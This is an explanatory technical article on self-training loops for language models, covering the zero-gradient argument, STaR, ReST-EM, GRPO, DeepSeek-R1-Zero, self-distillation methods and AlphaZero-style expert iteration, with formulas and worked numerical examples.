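# Self-training loops: how language models learn from their own outputs, self-play and self-generated rewards

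## How a model can be trained on its own outputs

A self-training loop repeatedly trains a language model on data the model itself has produced. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Software generates text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, some right and some wrong. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. Ordinary training uses text written by people, such as web pages, books and answers from hired experts. In a self-training loop, the model generates the text, and people supply at most the questions and a way to check the answers.

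*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to train a model on its own outputs. Expert-written data is expensive and scarce, and once a model nears human level in some domain, human feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. Work on the idea has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and put 340 in the class where a model generates data, rewards or teaching signals that update its own weights. Of those 340, 69% date from 2026.

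### One round of the loop

Each pass through the loop, or round, has four steps.

1. A problem comes in, such as a maths question or a programming task.
2. The model writes several attempts at it.
3. Each attempt gets a score.
4. A training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

The changed model then writes the attempts for the next round. Collecting one large batch of attempts at the start and training on it throughout would take less computation, but those attempts become less like the current model's as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 report on a family of mathematical models, compares the two methods on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They performed about equally early in training. Later, fresh sampling from the current model did clearly better on both benchmarks, presumably because the model had by then moved well away from the one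 that wrote the old attempts, which is roughly the explanation the report gives.

These steps involve three roles. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls them the proposer, which writes the problems; the solver, which attempts them; and the verifier, which supplies the training signal. Other papers call the proposer a Challenger, Conjecturer or Questioner. The model being trained is always the solver. In the simplest loops, people fill the other two roles in advance by supplying a fixed list of questions and an answer to each. In the most closed loops, one model plays all three roles.

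The verifier can be a proof checker, software tests, a second model, or the model's own confidence in its answer. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers with some guarantee of correctness and call the rest judges. Liu and colleagues use it for anything that scores an attempt, and this broader sense is more useful for comparing loops.

### How a score becomes a change in the weights

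Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make each text in the set more probable. A self-training loop usually fine-tunes the model only on its own attempts that passed the check.

Reinforcement learning works from a numerical reward, and it can make bad attempts less probable as well as good ones more probable. A common algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of attempts at one problem and scores each against the others: if attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its adjusted score is

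$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the groups have to be fairly large because training depends on this comparison. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs and needs no numerical reward. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it.

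Researchers often measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If pass@8 is high but pass@1 is low, the model can produce right answers to many problems but does so unreliably.

*DeepSeekMath* writes all of these training methods as one formula, which takes the direction in weight space that makes a given attempt more probable, multiplies it by a coefficient, and averages over attempts. Plain fine-tuning sets every coefficient to 1. Fine-tuning on filtered attempts uses 1 for correct attempts and 0 for incorrect ones, and GRPO uses the adjusted score above. This raises the question of what happens if every coefficient is 1 and the attempts are the model's own.

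### Why copying alone teaches nothing

Nothing happens, on average. Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to some question. Fine-tuning on $y$ moves the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, which equals $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)/p_\theta(y)$. Now average over answers drawn from the model itself, so that $y$ turns up with probability $p_\theta(y)$:

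$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

When a model trains on its own samples, all the improvement comes from selecting or weighting them. Without that, each sample still pushes the model's weights in some direction, but the pushes cancel on average because the probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1. Suppose a question has a right answer with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.7, and a single number, the right answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), controls the split. Training on the right answer raises the logit by 0.7 units, and training on the wrong answer lowers it by 0.3. The right answer comes up 30% of the time, so the average push is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 =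 0. If the wrong answers are dropped, only the first term is left, an upward push of 0.21.

In reinforcement learning, the same identity lets policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from every reward without biasing the update, because the subtracted part multiplies a term whose average is zero (Irpan, 2017). GRPO uses its group average as the baseline.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the argument on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They had the model answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell by 60% over four rounds.

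That does not contradict the zero-gradient result, because the loop did not meet its conditions. The loop fitted each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer instead of towards its own distribution. It also sampled with top-p truncation, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, so whenever one token had 95% of the probability, the sampler always chose it. When Sumit and colleagues removed both features, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last. This was a single run, but its result agrees with the algebra.

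*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on privacy risks in fine-tuning, proves that the average update is zero when a model trains on complete answers it generated itself. The paper notes that this result does not hold in every setup. For example, many training setups divide the loss by the length of the answer, which gives short answers extra weight and can make the average update non-zero. The paper adds that a non-zero average need not point in a useful direction, so a loop can change a model a good deal without teaching it anything.

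Some methods are reported to improve a model without any filter, and they are the best challenge to the idea that all the gains come from selection. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) fine-tunes a model on all of its sampled responses, with no stored answers and no votes. A fresh copy of the starting model also improved when trained on those responses, which suggests that the responses themselves were useful. The paper's analysis suggests that part of the gain comes from sampling at a temperature (a setting that controls how random the draws are) slightly below 1. Training on such samples moves the model in about the same direction as minimising its entropy would. At temperature 0.8, an answer with 60% of the probability against a rival's 40% comes up about 62% of the time, so the training data leans slightly further towards the answer the model already preferred. This also weights the data,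 using the model's own probabilities, and it should help where the preferred answers tend to be right. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the paper also finds that training changed which tokens ranked highest, which a change of temperature alone cannot do.

### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 problems eight times, and 30% of the 8,000 attempts, or 2,400, are correct. If the model is fine-tuned on all 8,000, the expected change is zero, because the data has the same mix of right and wrong answers that the model already produces. Fine-tuning on only the 2,400 correct attempts removes the wrong answers. On a problem the model had a 30% chance of solving, this raises each correct answer's share of the data by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The model wrote all the text in both datasets, so the only new information in the second comes from the verifier's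 8,000 verdicts, which determined which attempts to keep.

How well this works depends on how the correct attempts are spread across problems. If the model had a 30% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 94% of problems would get at least one correct answer in eight attempts ($1 - 0.7^8$). In real problem sets, the chance varies more from problem to problem. The table below shows a made-up but more plausible split with the same 30% average. Its last two columns are expected counts.

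| Problems | Chance per attempt | Correct attempts | Problems with at least one correct attempt | Problems with both right and wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 90% | 1,440 | 200 | 114 |
| 400 middling | 30% | 960 | 377 | 377 |
| 400 hard | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 30% | 2,400 | 577 | 491 |

Pass@1 is 30% and pass@8 is about 58%. Most of the filtered dataset (1,440 of 2,400 attempts) comes from problems the model nearly always solves, so training on it mostly teaches the model to repeat what it already does. The hard problems contribute no attempts to the dataset, so the model can improve on them only if some skill carries over from the other problems.

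GRPO makes better use of the easy problems but has the same limitation. If all eight attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every adjusted score is zero and the group of attempts produces no update. This happens for about half of the problems here. In the rest, the rarer outcome gets the larger push. With two correct attempts out of eight, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58; with seven out of eight, the single wrong attempt scores −2.65. A reinforcement-learning run in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had a similar proportion of groups without updates. Only about 135 of roughly 250 groups in its first round produced any update.

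Measurements on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, show that a model's success rate varies between puzzles. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 0.410, a pass@2 of 0.538 and a pass@4 of 0.639 before training. If every puzzle had been equally hard for it, pass@4 would have been about 0.88. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct first attempts raised pass@1 to 0.552. Fine-tuning it on revisions of its own attempts raised pass@1 to 0.630 with a correctness filter and to 0.529 without one. The gain without a filter is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, because a revision starts from an earlier attempt and so is not a sample from the distribution that training adjusts. The filter added about ten percentage points, but this was measured on only one model and one kind of puzzle.

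### Self-training and distillation

If a stronger model supplied the answers to the 400 hard problems in the example, the training would be distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Researchers disagree about whether distillation can count as self-improvement. Yang and colleagues allow teacher models as long as the process runs without people. Liu and colleagues are stricter, and call it distillation when a stronger model writes the problems and checks the answers for a weaker one. The stricter definition seems more useful, because a teacher can supply answers that the student would almost never produce, which filtering the student's own attempts can't do.

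Xu and colleagues tested how much the source of the training signal matters. They gave Qwen3-8B three rounds of light fine-tuning on the same stream of problems, with about the same number of training examples per round, and varied only the source of the signal. The base model got just under 18% right on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Distillation from a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, added 13 to 16 points in each of three runs. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers where they agreed with its majority vote changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Fine-tuning on its own answers filtered against the true solutions added 1.8 points in a single run.

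The gap was also large on the 22 problems that the base model solved at most five times each in 1,408 tries. Distillation produced a statistically detectable improvement on 8 to 11 of them per run, and self-training on 0 to 2. This is decent evidence that self-training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, but it does not prove a hard limit. The base model had never solved ten of the 22 problems, and on those the difference between the methods was not significant. Three rounds is also a short schedule, and the researchers claim only that this particular regime does not extend the range of problems the model can solve.

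### Games, curricula and where the idea comes from

Programs learned from their own play long before language models existed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, improved by playing against a copy of itself. One side adjusted how it evaluated positions during the game while the other kept its settings fixed, and the fixed side adopted the new settings when they proved better. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network, learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and surpassed the strongest existing programs by combining self-play with search.

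Checkers, chess and Go are zero-sum games, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two copies of one program make well-matched opponents, and such games have a clear target, the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own play. Many papers also use "self-play" for loops in which a proposer writes problems for a solver, but Liu and colleagues argue in the slides for their paper that these loops are not zero-sum and have no Nash equilibrium.

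In a zero-sum game between a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them, the proposer scores when the solver fails, so it could win by writing impossible or garbled problems. Designers often reward it instead for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, so both can do well at once. The game then works more like an automatic curriculum, a sequence of exercises whose difficulty adjusts to the solver's ability, and what the solver learns depends heavily on how the designers reward the proposer.

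Games also come with an exact verifier that works without human effort. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won in any position that play can reach, and they can be applied as often as needed. Few language tasks have such a verifier. Someone has to write the stored answer to a maths question, and an attempt can match it even if the reasoning is wrong. Software tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to test. Essays and advice have no equivalent rules, so the loop has to use a person or another model as the verifier, and either can be wrong.

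## Training on the attempts that reach the right answer

Comparing an attempt with a stored answer checks only the attempt's last line, but it is easy to do, and many datasets of maths and quiz questions already include the answers. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a self-training loop from 2022, relies almost entirely on this check.

### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a dataset of questions and answers without worked reasoning, and about ten worked examples for the prompt. Its loop has five steps.

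1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes step-by-step reasoning (a "rationale") and an answer for every question.
2. The loop keeps the rationales that end in the stored answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If this one ends in the stored answer, the loop keeps it and deletes the hint from the training example.
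4. Fine-tuning trains the original model, not last round's, on everything kept.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. They added it because the plain loop runs dry once the model stops solving new questions.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

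| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. STaR's CommonsenseQA figures are the best that any round reached on the development set, so they are slightly inflated. Hints raised accuracy by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but hardly at all on GSM8K, where hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions. Hints helped most with addition. Without them, the model learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter, while with them it learned several lengths at once. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. The older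 and smaller GPT-2 never began to improve, even on arithmetic.

There is a neat way to see what a hint is for. Write $p(r \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces rationale $r$ for question $x$. Sampling a great many rationales and keeping those that reach the answer $a$ gives the distribution

$$p(r \mid x, a) \propto p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r).$$

A model that conditioned on the hint perfectly would sample from this same distribution in one attempt instead of hundreds. But prompted models condition imperfectly, and can write text that arrives at the stated answer without supporting it. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried hints and got substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. Their method leaves out hints and samples more attempts.

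### ReST and expectation-maximisation

That method descends from Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) developed in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* for translation, where a sentence can have several correct translations. ReST scores outputs with a separately trained model instead of checking them against a stored answer. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each sentence. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model only on translations that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. Generating the translations takes a lot of compute, so ReST reuses each batch for several rounds of training.

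On a German-to-English benchmark, supervised training gave an average score of 70.9 out of 100. Adding the model's own unfiltered samples raised it to 71.9, close to the zero gain expected from the zero-gradient argument. One batch with four Improve steps gave 77.8, and a second batch raised the score to 83.1. The same scorer filtered the data and produced these scores, so they probably overstate the gain in quality, although human raters did prefer ReST's translations to the supervised model's.

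Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for tasks where an attempt is either right or wrong, and called the result ReST-EM. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden data and fitting a model to the guess. Here the hidden data is what a correct solution looks like. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $P_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$ be the model's chance of solving $x$. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

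$$\log P_\theta(x) \;\ge\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. The E-step picks the $q$ that makes this bound exact, which is the current model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(x)}.$$

The M-step moves the weights so that the model comes closer to $q$. In practice that means fine-tuning on the correct samples:

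$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

If the M-step could fit $q$ exactly, a single round would raise the success rate to 100% on every problem the model had any chance of solving. Real rounds gain far less because one set of weights has to fit all the problems. If each step finds its optimum, the bound on the training problems never gets worse, but the derivation doesn't cover new problems.

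Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on PaLM 2, a family of Google models, with 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with the number of rounds, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, the larger model's test accuracy rose about 6.3 points in all, mostly in the first round, and reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

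To check whether repeated rounds help, they also ran a single round on MATH with three times as many samples. It reached 40.3%, a little below the later rounds. This is weak evidence for repetition. They ran each setting once, and in another test accuracy dipped when they went from 2,000 training questions to 4,000, so run-to-run noise may be as large as the differences.

### From a few rounds to hundreds

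ReST-EM samples a large batch, trains on it for a long time, and samples again. If it took only one small training step before sampling again, that step would follow the gradient of the M-step objective at $\theta = \theta_t$, which is $\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$. This is the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues had already noted this connection for STaR, whose filter drops the gradient of every failed attempt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is therefore the same filter with very short rounds. This also holds for GRPO, because its baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

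The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach much further with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had been trained only to continue text, with no fine-tuning on human solutions. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer (or code that passed its tests) and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model generated them in batches of 8,192, or roughly 650 rounds, compared with three for ReST-EM on MATH. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew much longer, and the model began to check and revise its work within a single answer, although the reward did not score this directly.

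DeepSeek's researchers conclude that pretrained models already have a good deal of reasoning ability, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power bring it out. This fits the evidence, but they note that the web pages in the pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of the ability may have come indirectly from a stronger model.

The reward also did not depend on anything between the question and the answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, the full DeepSeek-R1 pipeline added a small set of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, the pipeline also sampled answers, filtered them and fine-tuned the model on those that passed, much as STaR does.

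Later work has tried to combine the two forms. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses a reward filter to choose promising beginnings of solutions. The model then writes new endings for them, and reinforcement learning trains it on those endings rather than having it copy the old ones. This did better than plain GRPO across several coding benchmarks and model families.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Filtering by final answer keeps lucky guesses along with sound solutions, and more guesses get through when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of its attempts at five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. Out of every 100 attempts, sound reasoning produces 10 correct answers and guessing produces 18 (a fifth of 90), so nearly two thirds of the training data is guesswork. If the answer is instead a number that a guess gets right 1% of the time, the share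 falls to about 8%.

Filtering helps even in the multiple-choice case. It raises the share of sound reasoning from 10% of the attempts to 36% of the filtered data, so a model that learns to reason soundly in general will do so more often in the next round. This works because guessing reaches the right answer much less often than sound reasoning does. A shortcut that is right nearly as often as sound reasoning would persist round after round, and so would a lucky rationale that the model memorised.

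The rationales that Zelikman and colleagues examined on CommonsenseQA had flaws of this kind. Some contained only the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it, with no explanation of why. Zelikman and colleagues also found that sampling at higher temperatures, to get correct attempts at more questions, consistently produced worse models than taking the model's single most likely attempt, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsensical. Yet Singh and colleagues successfully sampled at a temperature of 0.7, one of the settings that had failed for STaR. This is probably because PaLM 2 was a much stronger model, so a larger share of its correct answers came from sound reasoning, though no one has tested this by comparing the two setups directly.

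One remedy is to score the steps as well as the answer. *ReST-MCTS** (2024) does this by combining search with a learned model that scores each step. Over two rounds of training on three small base models, it mostly outperformed both ReST-EM and a loop in which the model judged its own answers. The scorer is also an imperfect verifier, since it is a model that can be wrong.

### How easy problems take over the training set

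In the earlier worked example, most of the filtered data came from problems that the model nearly always solved. This imbalance arises because, in practice, people leave out the E-step's division by $P_{\theta_t}(x)$, which would give every problem the same weight. They instead pool all the correct samples in the M-step, so a problem counts in proportion to how often the model already solves it.

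The table shows this effect in the simplified model of the previous section, where one logit controls the chance of a right answer. It gives the average first push on that logit for problems of different difficulty. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Chance of a correct attempt | All correct attempts pooled | Equal weight per problem | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
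| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

When all the correct solutions are pooled, the easiest problems make up most of the data but change the model little, and the hardest supply almost none. This fits the results of Singh and colleagues, who found the largest gains on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. To limit this imbalance, they kept at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 attempts per problem, one that the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 29 solutions, and one that it solves 3% of the time would supply about one. The cap reduces that ratio from about 30 to about 10.

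Giving every problem equal weight would go further, but correct answers to the hardest problems are the most likely to be flukes. If a model reasons soundly on 1% of its attempts at a problem and guesses correctly on another 1%, half the solutions it keeps are lucky guesses, and equal weighting would give them as much influence as any others.

Many recent loops drop the problems that are easiest and hardest for the model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in loops where a model writes its own problems. The solver attempts each problem several times, and the loop keeps the problem only if about half of the attempts give the most common answer. This concentrates training on problems where the attempts' combined effect on the model is strongest. However, the loop never trains on the hardest problems, and agreement with the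 most common answer is only a proxy for correctness.

### Self-distillation: using the hint to mark the attempt

All these methods give each attempt a single score. If a 300-line program fails because of one wrong index, GRPO penalizes all of its tokens equally. Some methods that spread in 2026 use extra information to judge each token separately, without a stronger model.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), works as follows. The model, as "student", attempts a problem. The software then builds a second prompt with the problem and some feedback $f$, such as an error message or, if another attempt at the problem succeeded, that attempt. The same model, now as "teacher", reads this prompt followed by the student's original attempt, and the software records the probability it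 gives to each possible next token. The teacher writes nothing new. Each candidate token $\hat y_t$ gets the score

$$A_t(\hat y_t) = \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that point. Training raises tokens that the feedback made more likely and lowers those it made less likely. In one example the model wrote a function to list the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback was that $n$ itself should not be included. The negative scores fell on the few tokens that caused the mistake. With no feedback the two probabilities are equal and every score is zero, so all the new information has to come in through $f$.

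SDPO can learn from a problem before the model has solved it once, which neither STaR without hints nor GRPO can do. On LiveCodeBench v6, a competitive-programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% after training with SDPO and 41.2% after training with a tuned version of GRPO. On problems that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, training with SDPO on a single problem found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

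The results are less striking when the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong and the teacher has to rely on other successful attempts. Across five tasks and two models, Hübotter and colleagues report an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that gap comes from chemistry questions with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. In the other nine cases, SDPO led by about one point on average, and GRPO was ahead in three of them.

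A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a complete reference solution. In the standard version, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model, and training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities along the student's own attempt. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, describe this as aligning the student with "solution-aware rationalizations". The phrase is close to STaR's word for its hints, but the two methods use the extra information quite differently.

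| | STaR's hint | SDPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | The correct answer | An error message or a correct attempt | A full reference solution |
| Who writes the attempt | The model with the hint | The model without it | The model without it |
| What training uses | The whole text, if its final answer is right | The teacher's probability for each token | The teacher's probability for each token |

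STaR trains the model to reproduce text that it wrote with help and might never have written alone. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) instead trains the student on text it writes without help, correcting it along the way. But OPSD never checks whether the teacher's preferences lead to a right answer.

The amount of information in the extra text also matters. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher either a full solution or, as in STaR, only the final answer. One task required calculations in base 9. With full solutions and a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's, the student came to do 89% of its calculations in base 9. With the answer alone, that share stayed below 4%, because the answer did not prompt the teacher to use base 9. An answer given as a hint can only bring out a method that the model would connect with it.

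A teacher that has the full solution in its prompt can be confident about a step that nobody could predict from the problem alone, and a student that copies this confidence learns to guess. *OGLS-SD* (2026) points out that a student without the solution can at best match the teacher's predictions averaged over the possible solutions. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) approximates such an average by hiding different parts of the solution and taking the mean of the teacher's predictions.

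It is also unclear how much of OPSD's benefit comes from the solution. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) proposed testing this by giving the teacher a worked example from a different problem, with a note that it is not a hint. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that students can improve without the correct solution, and that on several maths benchmarks another problem's solution worked better than the right one. Some of the gain must therefore come from how a longer prompt changes the teacher's writing in general. This would also explain why OPSD helps most when the teacher runs in a long-reasoning mode and the student does not.

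The reference solution still seems to help somewhat. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that having the solution makes the teacher better at solving the problem and at recovering from a bad start, but not reliably better at recognising errors in the student's attempt, which is its role in the method. A "purified" version of the training signal preserved accuracy better, so the solution can help when the method separates its effect from the rest of the signal.

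## Expert iteration: using search to produce better training data

Search can find better attempts than the model makes on its own, while filtering can only pick out the good ones it already makes. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move plays much better than the same program without looking ahead. Expert iteration trains the program's neural network to immediately pick the move that the search would have chosen, then runs the search again with the improved network.

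Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The "expert" is a tree search that uses the apprentice to decide which continuations to examine. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
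2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favours.
3. Training produces a new apprentice that imitates those records.
4. The new apprentice guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Search with a trained apprentice won 97% of games against plain search. The network halved the speed of the search, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against its original version, so the slowdown mattered little. Later apprentices, playing without any search, also outplayed the experts from earlier in training.

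Expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger play than REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that learns only from who won. The comparison used five training runs of each method, all from the same starting network. Expert iteration's progress depends on how much better the search plays than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice can match the search.

### From visit counts to a training target

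*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses the same idea on a much larger scale. Its network takes a position as input and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through possible continuations, favouring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the network and good results in earlier simulations. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds that estimate to the running average of every move on the path. The search therefore visits moves that lead to bad positions less and less often.

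The visit counts at the current position become the training target. If move $a$ received $N_a$ visits, its target probability is

$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a}{\sum_b N_b}.$$

The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays the game to the end and records the result $z$. Training then minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the network to predict the result, the second trains it to match the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

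Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search runs 100 simulations. The network gives move A the highest probability, but the search finds a strong reply to it, so most of the later visits go to move B. The numbers below are made up.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Target | Push on the move's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
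| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second term of the loss is 1.18 here, and would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the target exactly. If the network predicted a result of 0.1 and the player won, the first term would be $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$.

The push on each raw score equals the target minus the network's probability. If the search returned the network's own probabilities, every push would be zero, just as when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples. The new information in the target comes from looking ahead and from the network's value estimates, which it learned from finished games scored under the rules.

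A game's result is one number for the whole game, but the search gives a separate target for every move, including the losing side's. STaR, by contrast, learns nothing from an attempt that ends in the wrong answer. Keeping the full distribution of visits also helps. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the visit distribution and another on only the most visited move. The two predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the first was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. They attribute this to the distribution penalising a mistake less when the search found two moves nearly equal.

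Most of the computation goes into producing the data. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train on them. Starting from random weights, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, which took about 20,000 chip-hours of game generation. In a 100-game match against Stockfish after training, it won 28 games and drew 72. It searched 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish searched 70 million, so it must have been far better at choosing which ones to examine.

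### What changes for proofs and text

A position on the Hex board that Anthony and colleagues used has at most 81 legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. No search could try every option even once, so searches usually sample a few candidate steps from the model and branch only among those. A step is usually longer than a token, such as one line of a proof.

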